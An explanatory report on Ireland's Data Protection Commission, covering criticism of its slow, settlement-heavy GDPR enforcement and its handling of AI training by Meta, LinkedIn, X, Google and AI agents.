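# Ireland's Data Protection Commission and the criticism of its AI enforcement by noyb and others

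## Why do privacy campaigners distrust Ireland's data regulator?

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) is Ireland's independent regulator for personal data. It enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which has applied since May 2018. Meta, Google, TikTok, X, LinkedIn and many other technology companies run their European business from Ireland, so an office of 295 people polices how those companies treat personal data across the EU. Campaigners have accused the DPC of leniency for most of the time since 2018. Their latest quarrel with it is about Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which began training AI models on European users' public posts in May 2025 without asking for consent. The distrust goes back to earlier cases about advertising, location tracking and people's access to their own data.

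The GDPR governs almost anything an organisation does with information about an identifiable person, from collecting it to analysing, sharing and deleting it. The organisation must have a legal basis for each use, explain the use clearly and keep the data no longer than it needs to. People can demand a copy of their data, ask for its deletion in some circumstances, and object to some uses. Two legal bases, consent and legitimate interest, recur in the disputes with technology companies. Consent must be freely given, specific and informed. Legitimate interest allows a use without consent if it is necessary for a legitimate purpose and people's rights do not outweigh that purpose, though people can still object. The law sets stricter conditions for special category data, such as data on health, religion, sexuality and political opinion. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its annual worldwide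 turnover for serious breaches.

### How a complaint travels to Dublin

Under the EU's one-stop-shop system, a company that operates in several member countries deals mainly with one regulator, its lead authority. This is the regulator in the country where the company has its main establishment, which the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* describes as typically the place of its central administration or of its key decisions about data. For much of the technology industry, that place is Dublin. Rudl (2026) writes in *Nur 400 Millionen Strafe für Googles jahrelangen Rechtsbruch*, an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, that low corporate taxes drew the companies there. Ireland now reportedly gets almost half of its corporation tax from three firms. Critics can point to that dependence as a motive for leniency, though it is not evidence about any particular decision.

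A user in Madrid can complain about Facebook to the Spanish authority, which forwards the case to Dublin and acts as go-between. From 2018 to the end of 2025, the DPC received 2,189 cross-border complaints and was the lead authority for 1,927 of them. Two-thirds of those came through a regulator in another country.

The DPC may settle a complaint, dismiss it or open a formal investigation, called an inquiry, which can end in a finding of infringement, an order or a fine. Before it decides a cross-border case, it must send a draft decision to the other regulators concerned, and any of them can lodge a "relevant and reasoned objection" under the GDPR. If the DPC will not amend the draft to meet the objection, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the national regulators sit, resolves the dispute with a decision that binds the DPC.

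The Data Protection Commission (2021) opened an inquiry in December 2018 into how WhatsApp informed people about its use of their data. It sent a draft decision to the other regulators two years later. After the EDPB told it to raise the proposed fine, it announced a final fine of €225 million in September 2021.

Even when the DPC is the lead authority, a regulator in another country can act without waiting for it in exceptional circumstances. The urgency procedure in Article 66 of the GDPR allows that regulator to take temporary measures on its own territory for up to three months. It can then ask the EDPB for an urgent opinion or an urgent binding decision. It can also go to the EDPB if it thinks the lead authority has failed to act where people's rights need urgent protection. But a temporary ban in one country protects only people there, so campaigners who want a practice stopped everywhere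 still need the DPC or the EDPB to act.

### noyb and the complaints of 2018

The DPC's most persistent opponent is noyb ("None of Your Business"), a Vienna group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems that brings complaints and lawsuits under EU data protection law. On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, it filed its first complaints against Google and three services now owned by Meta (Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp). It argued that the companies had no valid legal basis for using people's data to personalise advertising.

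France's regulator resolved the Google complaint in eight months, fining the company €50 million in January 2019. The complaints against the other services were still pending at the time (WeLiveSecurity, 2019). The comparison embarrassed the Irish regulator, but it is not quite fair. The French regulator had concluded that Google's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions about data, so the case stayed out of the one-stop-shop and France had no foreign objections to deal with.

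The Meta complaints, which noyb had brought for individuals in Belgium, Germany and Austria, were not decided until the end of 2022. The DPC's draft decisions did more lasting damage to campaigners' trust than the delay. *European court dismisses Irish watchdog's case against EU data board*, in the Irish Times, reports that the drafts largely favoured Meta on the central point, finding that the complainants had not shown that Meta needed their consent. Other regulators objected, and in December 2022 the EDPB sided with them and told the DPC to withdraw those findings. The DPC then ruled that the services had been using data for behavioural advertising without a legal basis, and it fined Meta. The Fiscal Council's *Box C Potential windfalls from data protection fines* (2024) lists the fines as €210 million for Facebook, €180 million for Instagram and €5.5 million for WhatsApp. On this evidence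 noyb has a solid case, because without the other regulators the DPC would have accepted the legal argument on which Meta's advertising business then rested.

The EDPB had also ordered fresh investigations into whether the three services used special category data. The DPC sued the board over that order in the EU's General Court, arguing that the board can settle a dispute over a draft decision but cannot direct a national regulator to investigate something new. On 29 January 2025 the court rejected that argument. It held that another regulator's objection may concern the scope of an investigation as well as its conclusions, and that the board may therefore order the lead authority to widen its inquiry and produce a new draft. The court also ordered the DPC to pay the board's costs. The DPC seems not to have appealed. Its annual report lists the proceedings as concluded and mentions no appeal,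 though it does mention appeals by the losing side in other cases.

In the DPC's defence, it had already carried out the board's other instructions, and the limits of the board's power were an open legal question until the court ruled. But a regulator that goes to court to avoid investigating Meta's use of people's most sensitive data will struggle to persuade people that it was only contesting a point of procedure. The ruling also did not resolve the complaints. The Brussels Times' *Personal data* quotes Schrems as saying that the case was "back to square one", nearly seven years after the complaints, and that a final decision could take years more.

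noyb's own lawsuit went less well. It had asked the Irish High Court to review the DPC's alleged failure to investigate further issues arising from the same three complaints. Two weeks before the General Court's judgment noyb agreed to drop the case and to contribute a fixed sum to the DPC's costs.

### Private settlements and a commissioner from Meta

Campaigners in Ireland also accuse the DPC of avoiding rulings by settling complaints. In May 2026 the campaign group Ekō published the story of a Norwegian who had objected in 2024 to Meta's use of personal data for direct marketing. Under Article 21 of the GDPR, a company must always stop such use when the person objects. In April 2026 the DPC asked the complainant to consider closing the matter by "amicable resolution". Its letter was mostly a statement from Meta, which said that since 2024 it had no longer processed objections to the use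 of certain information for ads, but would undertake not to phone, text or email the complainant. The DPC took this to mean that Meta had honoured the objection. The complainant refused the settlement.

The disagreement is about what "direct marketing" covers. Meta's undertaking would satisfy someone who only wanted to stop promotional messages, but Ekō and the complainant mean the advertising on Facebook itself, which Meta selects by profiling its users. Whether the term covers that advertising is a legal question affecting every user in Europe, and a private settlement leaves it unanswered. Johnny Ryan, who directs the enforcement unit of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, accused the DPC of "procedurally evading its responsibility to investigate and enforce against Meta". Ekō argues that, under EDPB guidelines, a case is unsuitable for settlement if it affects many people, reflects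 a systemic failure and is likely to recur.

The DPC defends settlements in general terms, writing in its annual report that they "can often be the optimal outcome for an individual" where the matter poses no risk to the person or rests on a misunderstanding. This is persuasive for ordinary complaints. The most common complaint to the DPC is that an organisation has not answered a person's request for a copy of their data, and someone who then receives the copy may not need a ruling.

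Still, cross-border complaints seldom lead to a formal decision. The DPC closed 208 of them in 2025, of which 163 ended in amicable resolution and only six in formal decisions. Two of the six decisions found no infringement. The other four brought reprimands, in one case with an order to change policies, but no fines. Settlement was already the usual outcome by September 2023, when it accounted for 83% of 1,097 closed complaints, according to DPC statistics that Ekō cites. It is unclear from these figures how many settled cases resembled the Norwegian one, but companies and users get few reasoned decisions to go by.

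Graham Doyle, a deputy commissioner, gave a further reason for the faster closures in a podcast by the law firm Arthur Cox (2026). When people who received their data after a complaint asked a second question, such as the legal basis for holding it, the DPC used to keep the file open. Now it treats the complaint as finished once they have the data. The change is defensible for an office whose caseload grew by 45% in a year, but it means that part of the improvement in closures comes from doing less on each case.

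Suspicion that the DPC is too close to Meta grew in October 2025, when Niamh Sweeney, formerly of Meta, became its third commissioner. Ekō mentions the appointment of "a former Meta spokesperson" and a previous commissioner's move to what it calls Meta's main law firm in Ireland. It also cites the memoir of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta executive, who wrote that the company regarded the DPC as its "lapdog". The DPC's annual report describes the appointment as the last step in a move from one commissioner to three, and does not discuss the objection.

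When people move between a regulator and the companies it regulates, they make the regulator harder to trust, whatever they do in office. But Sweeney's appointment is weak evidence of favouritism in actual cases. Sweeney is one of three commissioners, and in the month the appointment took effect, the DPC sent Meta a draft decision proposing one of the regulator's largest fines. The DPC later defended that draft in court.

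### Severity, collection and speed

"Leniency" can mean small fines, unpaid fines or decisions that come too late. Critics and defenders of the regulator switch between these meanings, and its record differs a good deal depending on which one is meant.

The DPC has a strong defence on the size of its fines. It imposed €4.04 billion between May 2018 and the end of 2025, and the total had reached about €4.5 billion by September 2026. The annual total rose from €785,000 in 2020 to €1.55 billion in 2023, including a €1.2 billion fine on Meta for sending data to the United States, then fell to €652 million in 2024, according to the Law Society's *DPC imposed fines of €652 million in 2024* (2025).

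But other regulators deserve part of the credit. The EDPB made the DPC raise the WhatsApp fine and overturned the reasoning in its draft decisions on Facebook and Instagram. In the €1.2 billion case, the DPC proposed stopping Meta's data transfers without a fine, but the EDPB's binding decision of April 2023 required one. The €530 million fine on TikTok in 2025 over data transfers to China is a better example for the DPC's defenders, because the DPC settled that case by consensus with its fellow regulators.

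Companies have paid barely €20 million of the €4.5 billion in fines, or less than half of one per cent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay its latest Irish fine* (2026). Of that, €17 million came from one Meta fine from March 2022. In 2025 the DPC collected €125,000, all of it from a public education body in Dublin.

Delays in collecting fines result more from Irish law than from a lack of effort by the Data Protection Commission (DPC). A fine is not payable until a court confirms it, according to the DPC's *Decisions* page. If the company does not appeal, the DPC asks the Circuit Court to confirm the fine. If the company appeals, the DPC cannot collect anything until the appeal is over, and large companies nearly always appeal. The DPC gains nothing from either delay or payment, since the money goes to the Irish treasury.

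Preliminary questions have also complicated the appeals. LinkedIn is contesting the whole of the DPC's 2024 decision to fine it €310 million, but the High Court agreed to determine first how closely judges may review such decisions and whether companies may bring new evidence. It heard three days of argument on those points in December 2025. Several other fines were on hold pending a WhatsApp case at the EU's top court, according to Digital Watch's *Billions in data protection fines remain unpaid* in January 2026. But when Meta persuaded the High Court to pause one appeal because of the WhatsApp litigation, the DPC challenged the pause and won in May 2025.

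The DPC can also order a company to change its practices, and such an order may take effect while the fine is still under appeal. Doyle told Arthur Cox that in the large cases on children's data, Instagram and TikTok made the required changes under DPC supervision while their appeals continued. These changes matter because they protect people in a way that paying a fine does not. In the TikTok case on China, however, the High Court suspended the DPC's orders in November 2025 until TikTok's appeal is decided, on condition that TikTok gave users more information about the transfers. The DPC appealed the suspension, and the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case.

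The DPC has most trouble answering the criticism that it is too slow. In September 2026 it fined Google €403 million for its handling of location data, the DPC's fourth-largest fine. Fortune's *Google fined €403 million by EU over location data privacy violations* (2026) lists the features at issue: Web & App Activity, which records browsing and searches; Location History, which maps where people have been; and Location Accuracy, part of the Android phone system. The DPC found that Google had not processed the data lawfully, fairly or transparently. It considered that people may not have known their location was used to help decide which advertisements they saw.

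In 2018, European consumer groups complained about Google's processing of user location data. The Data Protection Commission (2020) opened its inquiry on 4 February 2020 and issued its decision more than six and a half years later. The decision covered conduct only up to February 2020, which allowed Google to reply that the case concerned "historical policies that have since been updated". But the DPC gave the company six months to bring its processing into line with the law, so it evidently thinks some problems remain. Agustín Reyna, head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, welcomed the decision but said, as Rudl reports, that enforcement this late can do as much harm as none. Google went to court over the fine in November, according to The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026), so payment is probably years away.

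Another complaint from 2018 has not produced a final decision. That July, a Facebook user asked Meta for all the personal data it held on him, including data in an internal warehouse called "Hive". Meta pointed him to its download tools, and he complained that they left out some of his data. In October 2025 the DPC sent Meta a preliminary draft that proposed a reprimand, an order to change how the company answers such requests from all users, and fines of €360 million to €430 million. Meta asked the High Court to stop the DPC from going ahead, arguing that one man's complaint could not be the basis for measures covering millions of users unless the DPC opened a separate inquiry on its own initiative.

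The Irish Times' *Meta loses High Court challenge to possible €430m fine* reported that Judge Siobhán Phelan rejected every ground of Meta's challenge in May 2026. The judge held that the GDPR gives a regulator the same powers whether an inquiry starts from a complaint or on the regulator's own initiative, and that the DPC must consider the full range of remedies once it finds an infringement. According to the judgment, quoted in the Law Society's *Meta’s challenge to DPC draft decision fails* (2026), those remedies "may extend to systemic deficiencies identified during the inquiry".

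The DPC deserves credit for winning that argument, but the win also supports its critics' case. If a single complaint can lead to changes for all of a company's users, the DPC cannot claim that it lacks the power to do more when it offers someone like the Norwegian complainant a private settlement. In the Hive case, the DPC described what it had sent Meta as only a "draft of a draft decision". The proposal must still go to the other European regulators, and a court would then have to confirm any fine before Meta had to pay it.

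## Was the DPC right to let Meta train AI without asking for consent?

The DPC ruled on the cases about advertising, location data and access requests years after the conduct took place, but it had the chance to act before Meta trained its AI. In March 2024 Meta told the DPC that it wanted to train its large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, on public content that adults had shared on Facebook and Instagram across the EU. In June it told users that a new privacy policy would take effect on the 26th. Meta planned to use the data without asking for consent, claiming a legitimate interest in using it to build its services. ITPro's *Meta delays plans to train AI using European user data* quotes the company as saying that people could object "using a form found in our Privacy Centre".

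On 6 June noyb filed complaints in 11 European countries and asked the regulators to use the urgency procedure. Its *Complaint* (2024) to the DPC objected to the use of data for "undefined forms" of AI technology and alleged breaches of the rules on legal basis, special category data, transparency, deletion and the right to object, among others. noyb also pointed out that the new policy covered non-public data. According to *AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025), a German law professor's critical account of the affair, Meta soon replied that it would use only public content and would not train its models on content from minors.

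Meta paused the plan on 14 June. In *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024), the regulator attributed the pause to its own "intensive engagement" with the company. That claim is credible because Meta itself complained that the DPC had asked it to delay, though noyb's complaints presumably added to the pressure. The pause also weakened noyb's case for emergency measures. Austria's regulator refused them partly because Meta had already stopped, according to noyb's *C081-06 Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*.

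In September 2024 the DPC asked the EDPB for a formal opinion on AI models, hoping for one answer that would hold across Europe. The board adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December. It accepted that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for training AI on personal data, but left regulators to judge each company's plan against general criteria. These include whether anonymised or synthetic (artificially generated) data would do instead, what people could reasonably expect, and whether a model might reproduce personal data from its training. Asking first was sensible, since other European regulators had overruled the DPC on Meta's advertising, but the DPC still had to decide what to do about Meta's AI training.

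### What the DPC agreed to

Meta revised its plan and announced on 14 April 2025 that training would begin on 27 May. Six days before that date, the DPC published its position in the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025). It explained that it had reviewed the new proposal, collected feedback from the other regulators and made recommendations, and it listed what Meta had done:

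- updated its explanations and notified all users in both 2024 and 2025;
- made the objection form easier to use;
- given users longer notice, and told them how to switch all their published posts to private;
- made sure the form worked inside the apps and throughout Europe;
- kept the form available for more than a year;
- updated its technical protections, including de-identification, filtering of the training data and filters on the model's output;
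- updated its risk assessments and its written case for relying on legitimate interest.

The DPC declined to stop Meta's training but kept the option of acting later. It wrote that Meta "has been responsive to the DPC's requests" and had introduced "significant measures and improvements", and it promised to "continue to assess compliance by all companies in this area". It did not write that the training was lawful, and, as Pesch observes, its statement does not refer to any provision of the GDPR. The news agency report *DPC approves use of users public personal data for Meta AI training*, by Agence Europe, therefore goes too far in treating the statement as approval.

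Waiting to see how things turn out is a riskier policy for AI training than for actions a company can reverse, because removing someone's data from a finished model is difficult. The DPC required Meta to report by October 2025 on how well the safeguards were working, but it does not appear to have published that report. Two people who attended a court hearing in Cologne in May 2025 told Pesch that the DPC planned no proceedings against Meta before October. The DPC lists an inquiry into X's AI training among those it announced in 2025, but none into Meta's.

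The safeguards also leave a gap for private messages. The DPC assured users that private posts were "not in scope", but Meta trains on people's interactions with its AI features as well as on public posts. Pesch found that by September 2025, Meta's information on objections made an exception for private messages that someone in the chat shares with its AI. One person can therefore make another's private message available to Meta for training, which the DPC's statement does not address.

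Still, Meta gave people more say than its rivals did. Pesch, a critic of Meta, concedes that many X users learned only from a viral post that X was training its model, Grok, on their tweets by default. The year's delay and the working objection form were real gains, and the DPC obtained them without issuing a fine or an order.

### Applying the test to one post

On 14 May 2025 noyb sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop, backed by the threat of a lawsuit. Meta replied that it was "fully compliant with EU data protection rules", according to Brussels Signal's *Meta takes on European digital rights watchdog over user data* (2025). On 12 May the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, had already asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction against the training. The court refused it on 23 May. Since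 the DPC had given no legal reasoning, the judgment, which the association has put online, is the most detailed public defence of Meta's position.

Courts apply the legitimate interest test in three steps: purpose, necessity and balance. Suppose Anna wrote a public Facebook post in 2015 about her friend Tom, who was having chemotherapy. Can Meta use the post to train its AI?

Having a legitimate purpose is the easiest part of the legitimate interest test for Meta to meet. EU law accepts commercial interests as legitimate if they are lawful, clearly stated and real. Meta told the Cologne court that it wanted to offer an assistant that could answer questions, help plan a holiday and draft texts, adapted to regional customs. The court found this specific enough, and the EDPB had already accepted AI training as a possible legitimate interest. noyb objects that the EU's Court of Justice has already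 refused to let Meta rely on legitimate interest for targeted advertising, and Schrems asked why the same argument should succeed when Meta wants to "suck up all data" for AI. The advertising ruling is more relevant to what users could expect, which is considered when balancing Meta's interests against theirs.

The question of necessity is harder. A company may not use personal data if a less intrusive method would serve its purpose equally well. noyb argues that Meta could have asked for consent, and that if a tenth of its users agreed, Meta would have enough data for its AI to learn Europe's languages. It adds that OpenAI and the French company Mistral built better models without access to social media data. The consumer association suggested using anonymised or synthetic data, or only people's conversations with Meta's AI. It also argued that Meta had to show a need for each piece of data,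 and information about Tom's chemotherapy isn't needed to teach an AI how Europeans write.

Meta answered that no alternative would work as well, especially for learning regional habits. The court also saw no sufficiently reliable alternative, at least in urgent proceedings. It refused to set conditions that no developer could meet, since that would defeat the EDPB's view that legitimate interest can justify training. This reasoning is a fair answer to the demand for proof about every post, but it is less convincing about consent. The judges said elsewhere in the judgment that consent is often hardly obtainable with reasonable effort, yet Meta had managed to notify all its users twice and could have included a yes-or-no question in the same message. Malta's regulator, the IDPC, also had doubts about necessity. It wrote in *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training*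 that the "broad unrestricted use of all public content" might be hard to square with the GDPR's rule against collecting more data than necessary.

The next step is to weigh Meta's interest against those of Anna and Tom. The outcome depends largely on what people could reasonably expect when they posted. The EDPB's criteria include whether the data were public, how the person was connected to the company, and what privacy settings were available. The Cologne court held that users should have expected AI training only from 26 June 2024, the date Meta first gave for its start. By that reasoning, Anna could not have foreseen it in 2015.

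The court still ruled for Meta on Anna's old posts, because she could make them private or object. The legal case for using years of old posts therefore depends heavily on the opt-out. noyb argues that this opt-out is too weak, since Meta honours it only for people who object before the training starts. At the hearing, Meta promised to leave data from people who object later out of future rounds of training, so the information would gradually fade. The judges thought this reduced the danger of irreversible harm. That may be true of Meta's later models, but Meta also releases models for anyone to download, and it can hardly recall the copies people already have.

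Tom is worse off, because only Anna can hide the post or object to its use. He may not even have a Facebook account. If a school or a company had published the post on its page, nobody could have objected. The court acknowledged all this but considered the intrusion fairly small. The post was already public and searchable, Meta had taken steps to de-identify the data, and the model is unlikely to reproduce unchanged a fact that appears once in an enormous dataset.

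That is probably right for a single post, but Pesch points to studies in which researchers extracted personal contact details and other training data from language models, including versions of Meta's Llama. She worries more that a model will mix retained data with invented details and make false statements about real people. The opt-in noyb prefers would have kept the post out only if Anna had happened to refuse, and her agreement could not have counted as Tom's consent.

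### The problem of other people's illnesses

Information about Tom's chemotherapy is health data, so Meta must do more than show that its interests outweigh his. Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of health data and other special category data unless an exception applies. The Court of Justice has held that if a company collects a mixed dataset as a whole, without being able to separate the sensitive items, a single such item brings the entire dataset under the ban. One exception covers information that people have "manifestly made public" about themselves. The Cologne court thought this would cover a public post by Anna about her own illness, but accepted that it does not cover Tom, who published nothing.

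Yet the judges declined to apply the ban. They relied on a 2019 ruling in which the Court of Justice held that a search engine must comply with the ban only after someone asks it to remove a result. They thought a similar rule should apply to AI training when the developer is not looking for sensitive data, so Tom would first have to ask for his information to be removed. Otherwise, they reasoned, nobody in the EU could train generative AI on large datasets, and lawmakers cannot have intended that when they passed the AI Act to make Europe a leader in the technology.

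This is the least persuasive part of the judgment. Tom can make a request only if he knows about Anna's post and suspects that Meta has used it. A search engine can drop a link when someone complains, but the judges accepted that data can be deleted from a trained model only to a limited extent. They also had to distinguish this case from two others in which the Court of Justice had refused to relax Article 9 for companies that were not seeking sensitive information. The judges recognised the uncertainty, since they left open a referral to the Court of Justice in a full trial.

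The DPC's statement does not mention special category data, which is striking because the DPC had just lost a lawsuit over whether it must investigate Meta's use of such data for advertising. The DPC had a reasonable case for letting Meta train on what users posted about themselves after June 2024. Its case was weaker for older posts, and weakest for sensitive information about people like Tom. The DPC could have pressed Meta to start with recent posts while it looked into the rest, and it has not publicly explained why it did not.

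### How far the Cologne ruling goes

The law firm Freshfields (2025) found the ruling convincing. Pesch did not, and *AI hot mess* criticizes, among other things, how the judges reached it. The DPC had published its statement the night before the hearing on 22 May. According to Pesch's two sources, one of whom was on the consumer association's side, the court remarked that it would probably have to follow the DPC's assessment. Pesch asks whether the DPC timed the statement to help Meta. There is no evidence that it did, and the approaching start of training is enough to explain the date.

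The weight the court gave to other authorities is a better reason for caution. It noted that its view matched the DPC's, although the DPC had not ruled. According to Hamburg's regulator at the hearing, the DPC had not prohibited the training so far and wanted to watch the consequences. The court also said that the EDPB had developed Meta's safeguards over several months, but by the DPC's own account, the board had supplied only general criteria and the recommendations to Meta came from the DPC. Hamburg's regulator had announced at the hearing that it would take urgent measures against Meta, then dropped the plan because of the judgment.

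The proceedings were also summary, so the judges made a quick provisional assessment. Meta had to show only that its version of the facts was more likely than not, and it relied partly on statements by one of its managers. Pesch reports that these did not meet Germany's formal requirements for sworn evidence. The judges could not refer questions to the Court of Justice. They considered only public posts because the association had left people's conversations with Meta's AI out of its application. The court also rejected the association's argument that pooling Facebook and Instagram data broke the EU's Digital Markets Act, because Meta was not linking the two accounts of the same person. The refusal of the injunction is final, as the law firm Loschelder (2025) notes, but it does not prevent a full trial.

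The Dutch foundation SOMI made a second attempt in Germany, applying for an injunction in Schleswig-Holstein a month after training had begun. In August 2025 the court dismissed the application for lack of urgency, without ruling on the legal argument. In its letter, noyb had threatened an EU-wide injunction and a class action. Schrems calculated that damages of €500 for each of about 400 million European users would come to some €200 billion. Pesch's timeline of the dispute, which runs to August 2025, includes no lawsuit by noyb.

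### The decision of March 2026

The DPC was preparing formal decisions on noyb's complaints while it negotiated safeguards with Meta. It sent noyb a preliminary draft decision on the Irish complaint on 23 April 2025, nine days after Meta had announced its new start date, and noyb responded within a week. According to noyb's *C081-01 Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*, noyb received a preliminary draft on a parallel complaint, which it had filed with the Norwegian Consumer Council, on 20 May, the day before the DPC's public statement.

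The DPC decided noyb's Irish complaint on 16 March 2026, 21 months after it was filed. noyb lists the case as "Lost" but does not give the grounds. It also lists its Spanish complaint as "Lost", but records no DPC decision in that case. The DPC's reasoning has not been found. It would normally appear in the EDPB's *Register of final one-stop-shop decisions*, but the register omits company names from Irish decisions, which makes any one of them hard to identify. It is therefore unclear whether the DPC found Meta's training lawful or rejected the complaint for some other reason. The DPC ought to make its reasons easy to find, because the training affects most Facebook and Instagram users in Europe.

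Lawmakers may settle part of the question. In 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying several digital laws, including the GDPR. Ireland's presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate legislation, followed in 2026 with a proposal on AI and legitimate interest, which noyb has attacked. The Irish government runs the presidency and the DPC is independent of the government, so the proposal is not evidence of how the DPC handles its cases. Unless the Council and the European Parliament adopt a change, the DPC must keep applying the existing test, including to people in Tom's position.

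## What else has the DPC done about AI, and does it count as enforcement?

The DPC treated Meta much as it treats other companies that want to use AI. Between 2021 and 2025 it held talks about roughly 180 AI products and services, which it calls supervision, and most of these talks ended in recommendations. When accused of leniency, the DPC mainly argues that supervision can change a product before it does harm, while a fine comes afterwards. It has also taken tougher measures, mostly against X, but none of its inquiries into AI models appears to have produced a decision.

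### How the DPC supervises AI

The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report on five years of this work, describes supervision as a "voluntary, engagement-driven model" and a "quasi-regulatory sandbox". In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops or tests a product under a regulator's supervision before offering it to the public. Engagement is voluntary because the GDPR does not generally require companies to get permission before they use personal data. A company must judge for itself whether its plan is lawful, and must consult the regulator only if its own assessment finds a high risk that it cannot reduce. But the DPC keeps its formal powers, so a company that ignores its advice risks an inquiry.

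Some companies approach the DPC months before a launch, and in other cases the DPC contacts them first. The DPC had 352 supervision engagements with technology companies in 2025, on AI and other matters, and started 200 of them itself, according to its annual report.

The company then hands over its documents, the most important of which is usually the data protection impact assessment. This describes what the company wants to do with personal data, what could go wrong for people and how it will protect them. If the company relies on legitimate interest, the DPC can also examine its written justification. Sometimes DPC staff ask to see the product. In February 2025, OpenAI told the DPC about ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks such as comparing flight prices or booking a restaurant table. The DPC asked for a demonstration of the system behind it, to check the protections OpenAI had described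 in writing.

After this review the DPC sends its recommendations, and the company decides what to change. The DPC may consult other regulators during the process, as when it worked with Poland's on Meta's plan to use facial recognition to detect scam advertisements that misuse pictures of celebrities. It may also require a report after launch on how well the safeguards are working. If the talks fail, the DPC can ask the company to pause, open an inquiry or apply to the High Court for an urgent order.

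The Data Protection Commission (2026) names Apple, DeepSeek, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok among the companies it has supervised on AI. Its AI workload is growing. *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* (Linkomies, May 2026) reported that AI made up a quarter of the DPC's engagement with companies, and that 79% of that work concerned generative AI, the kind that produces text or images.

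### What companies changed

The DPC's most common concern was transparency, meaning whether a company tells people clearly what it does with their data. According to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026), it came up in 72% of the supervision team's decisions. These were not formal rulings. Some companies had withheld information for reasons they thought legitimate, since fraudsters who knew how a detection system worked might learn to evade it. The DPC insisted that a company must inform people before it uses their data, and that explaining later does not make up for failing to do so.

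OpenAI rewrote its help page on safety and privacy and added notices urging users to monitor ChatGPT Agent. The online marketplace Etsy, which was introducing a customer support chatbot, added a link to its help page and stated how long it would keep the transcripts. Clearer information is useful, especially about a program that can act in someone's name. But providing it is one of the easiest changes a company can make, and it does not settle whether the company may use the data.

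LinkedIn made larger changes. In March 2025 it told the DPC that it would start training its own generative AI on EU members' data in early November. According to the *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025), LinkedIn then agreed to use fewer kinds of data from a shorter period, improved its measures to exclude the data of under-18s, and added filters against sensitive content, such as posts on trade union pages. Members can opt out in their settings. The cuts to the data protect members better than another notice would, because they also cover people who never read notices.

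The DPC wrote that it "has not approved, or found compliant" LinkedIn's AI training, though it saw no need for further intervention "at present". LinkedIn members therefore still do not know whether the training is lawful. In 2024, the DPC decided that LinkedIn could not rely on legitimate interest for its targeted advertising, a decision LinkedIn is appealing. AI training is a different use of data and might pass the legitimate interest test, but the DPC has not published an analysis of whether it does.

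### X and Grok

The DPC has been much tougher on X. In August 2024 it urgently applied to the High Court for an order to "suspend, restrict or prohibit" X's use of personal data in public posts to train Grok. By September X had committed to permanently stop using the disputed data. Newsday reported that X did so only after the DPC took it to court.

This was enforcement in any ordinary sense, and quick by the DPC's standards. But because X gave way, the court did not rule on the training itself. noyb complained that the outcome left the core legal question unanswered. That seems right, since the DPC opened a formal inquiry in April 2025 into X's use of public posts to develop the Grok models. The inquiry covers the legal basis for the training, whether X was using the posts for a purpose compatible with the original one, and what X told users. By the end of 2025 X had answered several rounds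 of questions, and the DPC was still gathering information. The DPC does not appear to have published a decision since.

The Data Protection Commission (2026) announced a second inquiry on 17 February, into the apparent use of Grok to create and publish sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. It will examine, among other things, whether X had a legal basis for using the data, built data protection into the design and assessed the risks when the law required it. There is no known decision in this case either, though ten months is not long for one of the DPC's large inquiries.

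The images cast doubt on the DPC's argument about prevention. The DPC lists X among the companies it supervises, but Graham Doyle, the deputy commissioner, said that it had been in contact with X about the matter since media reports emerged "a number of weeks ago". The announcement mentions no earlier talks about the risk. Voluntary supervision works best with companies that disclose their plans and want to stay on good terms with the regulator. It offers less protection against a company that launches a product first and disputes the regulator's objections afterwards.

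### One slow inquiry and one ruling

The Data Protection Commission (2024) opened an inquiry into Google on 12 September 2024. The inquiry is fairly narrow and concerns whether Google met any duty it had to carry out an impact assessment before using Europeans' personal data to develop PaLM 2, a large language model. According to Fortune (2024), Google's AI products were already running on PaLM 2's successor, Gemini, at the time.

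More than two years later, the DPC does not appear to have decided the case. Its annual report does not include the inquiry among the large cross-border cases that reached a key stage in 2025. This delay is harder to excuse than the one over Grok's training, because it should be easier to establish whether a company had to do an assessment, and did it, than whether the training was lawful. Any finding will also concern a model that Google has long since replaced.

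The DPC has made a formal finding about a related technology, but against the Irish state. When people applied for a Public Services Card, the Department of Social Protection created facial templates, which software can use to match faces. In June 2025 the DPC ruled that the department had no valid legal basis for this, had kept the templates unlawfully and had not explained the practice clearly enough. It fined the department €550,000 and ordered it to stop within nine months unless it could find a legal basis. The department has appealed.

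Facial matching is very different from training a chatbot, although the DPC does count facial recognition among the kinds of AI it supervises. The decision is a useful comparison because the DPC ruled on the legal basis, a question it left open with Meta and LinkedIn, and gave its reasons.

### Private messages and AI agents

The DPC took its firmest position on AI training in late 2026, in relation to AI agents. An agent such as ChatGPT Agent can do more for its user if it has access to the user's accounts, but those accounts also contain other people's information. Suppose Tom emails Anna about his chemotherapy, and Anna later connects an agent to her inbox. Tom has not agreed to this and probably does not know that the agent exists.

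In November the DPC asked X to stop training AI on information about other people that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, which relied on reporting by Politico.

The DPC went further on 4 December, when its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) revealed that several companies had planned to train AI on data that agents and similar tools extracted from private messages. The DPC called such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and wrote that it does not comply with the GDPR. It had obtained "clear commitments" from the companies not to train AI this way.

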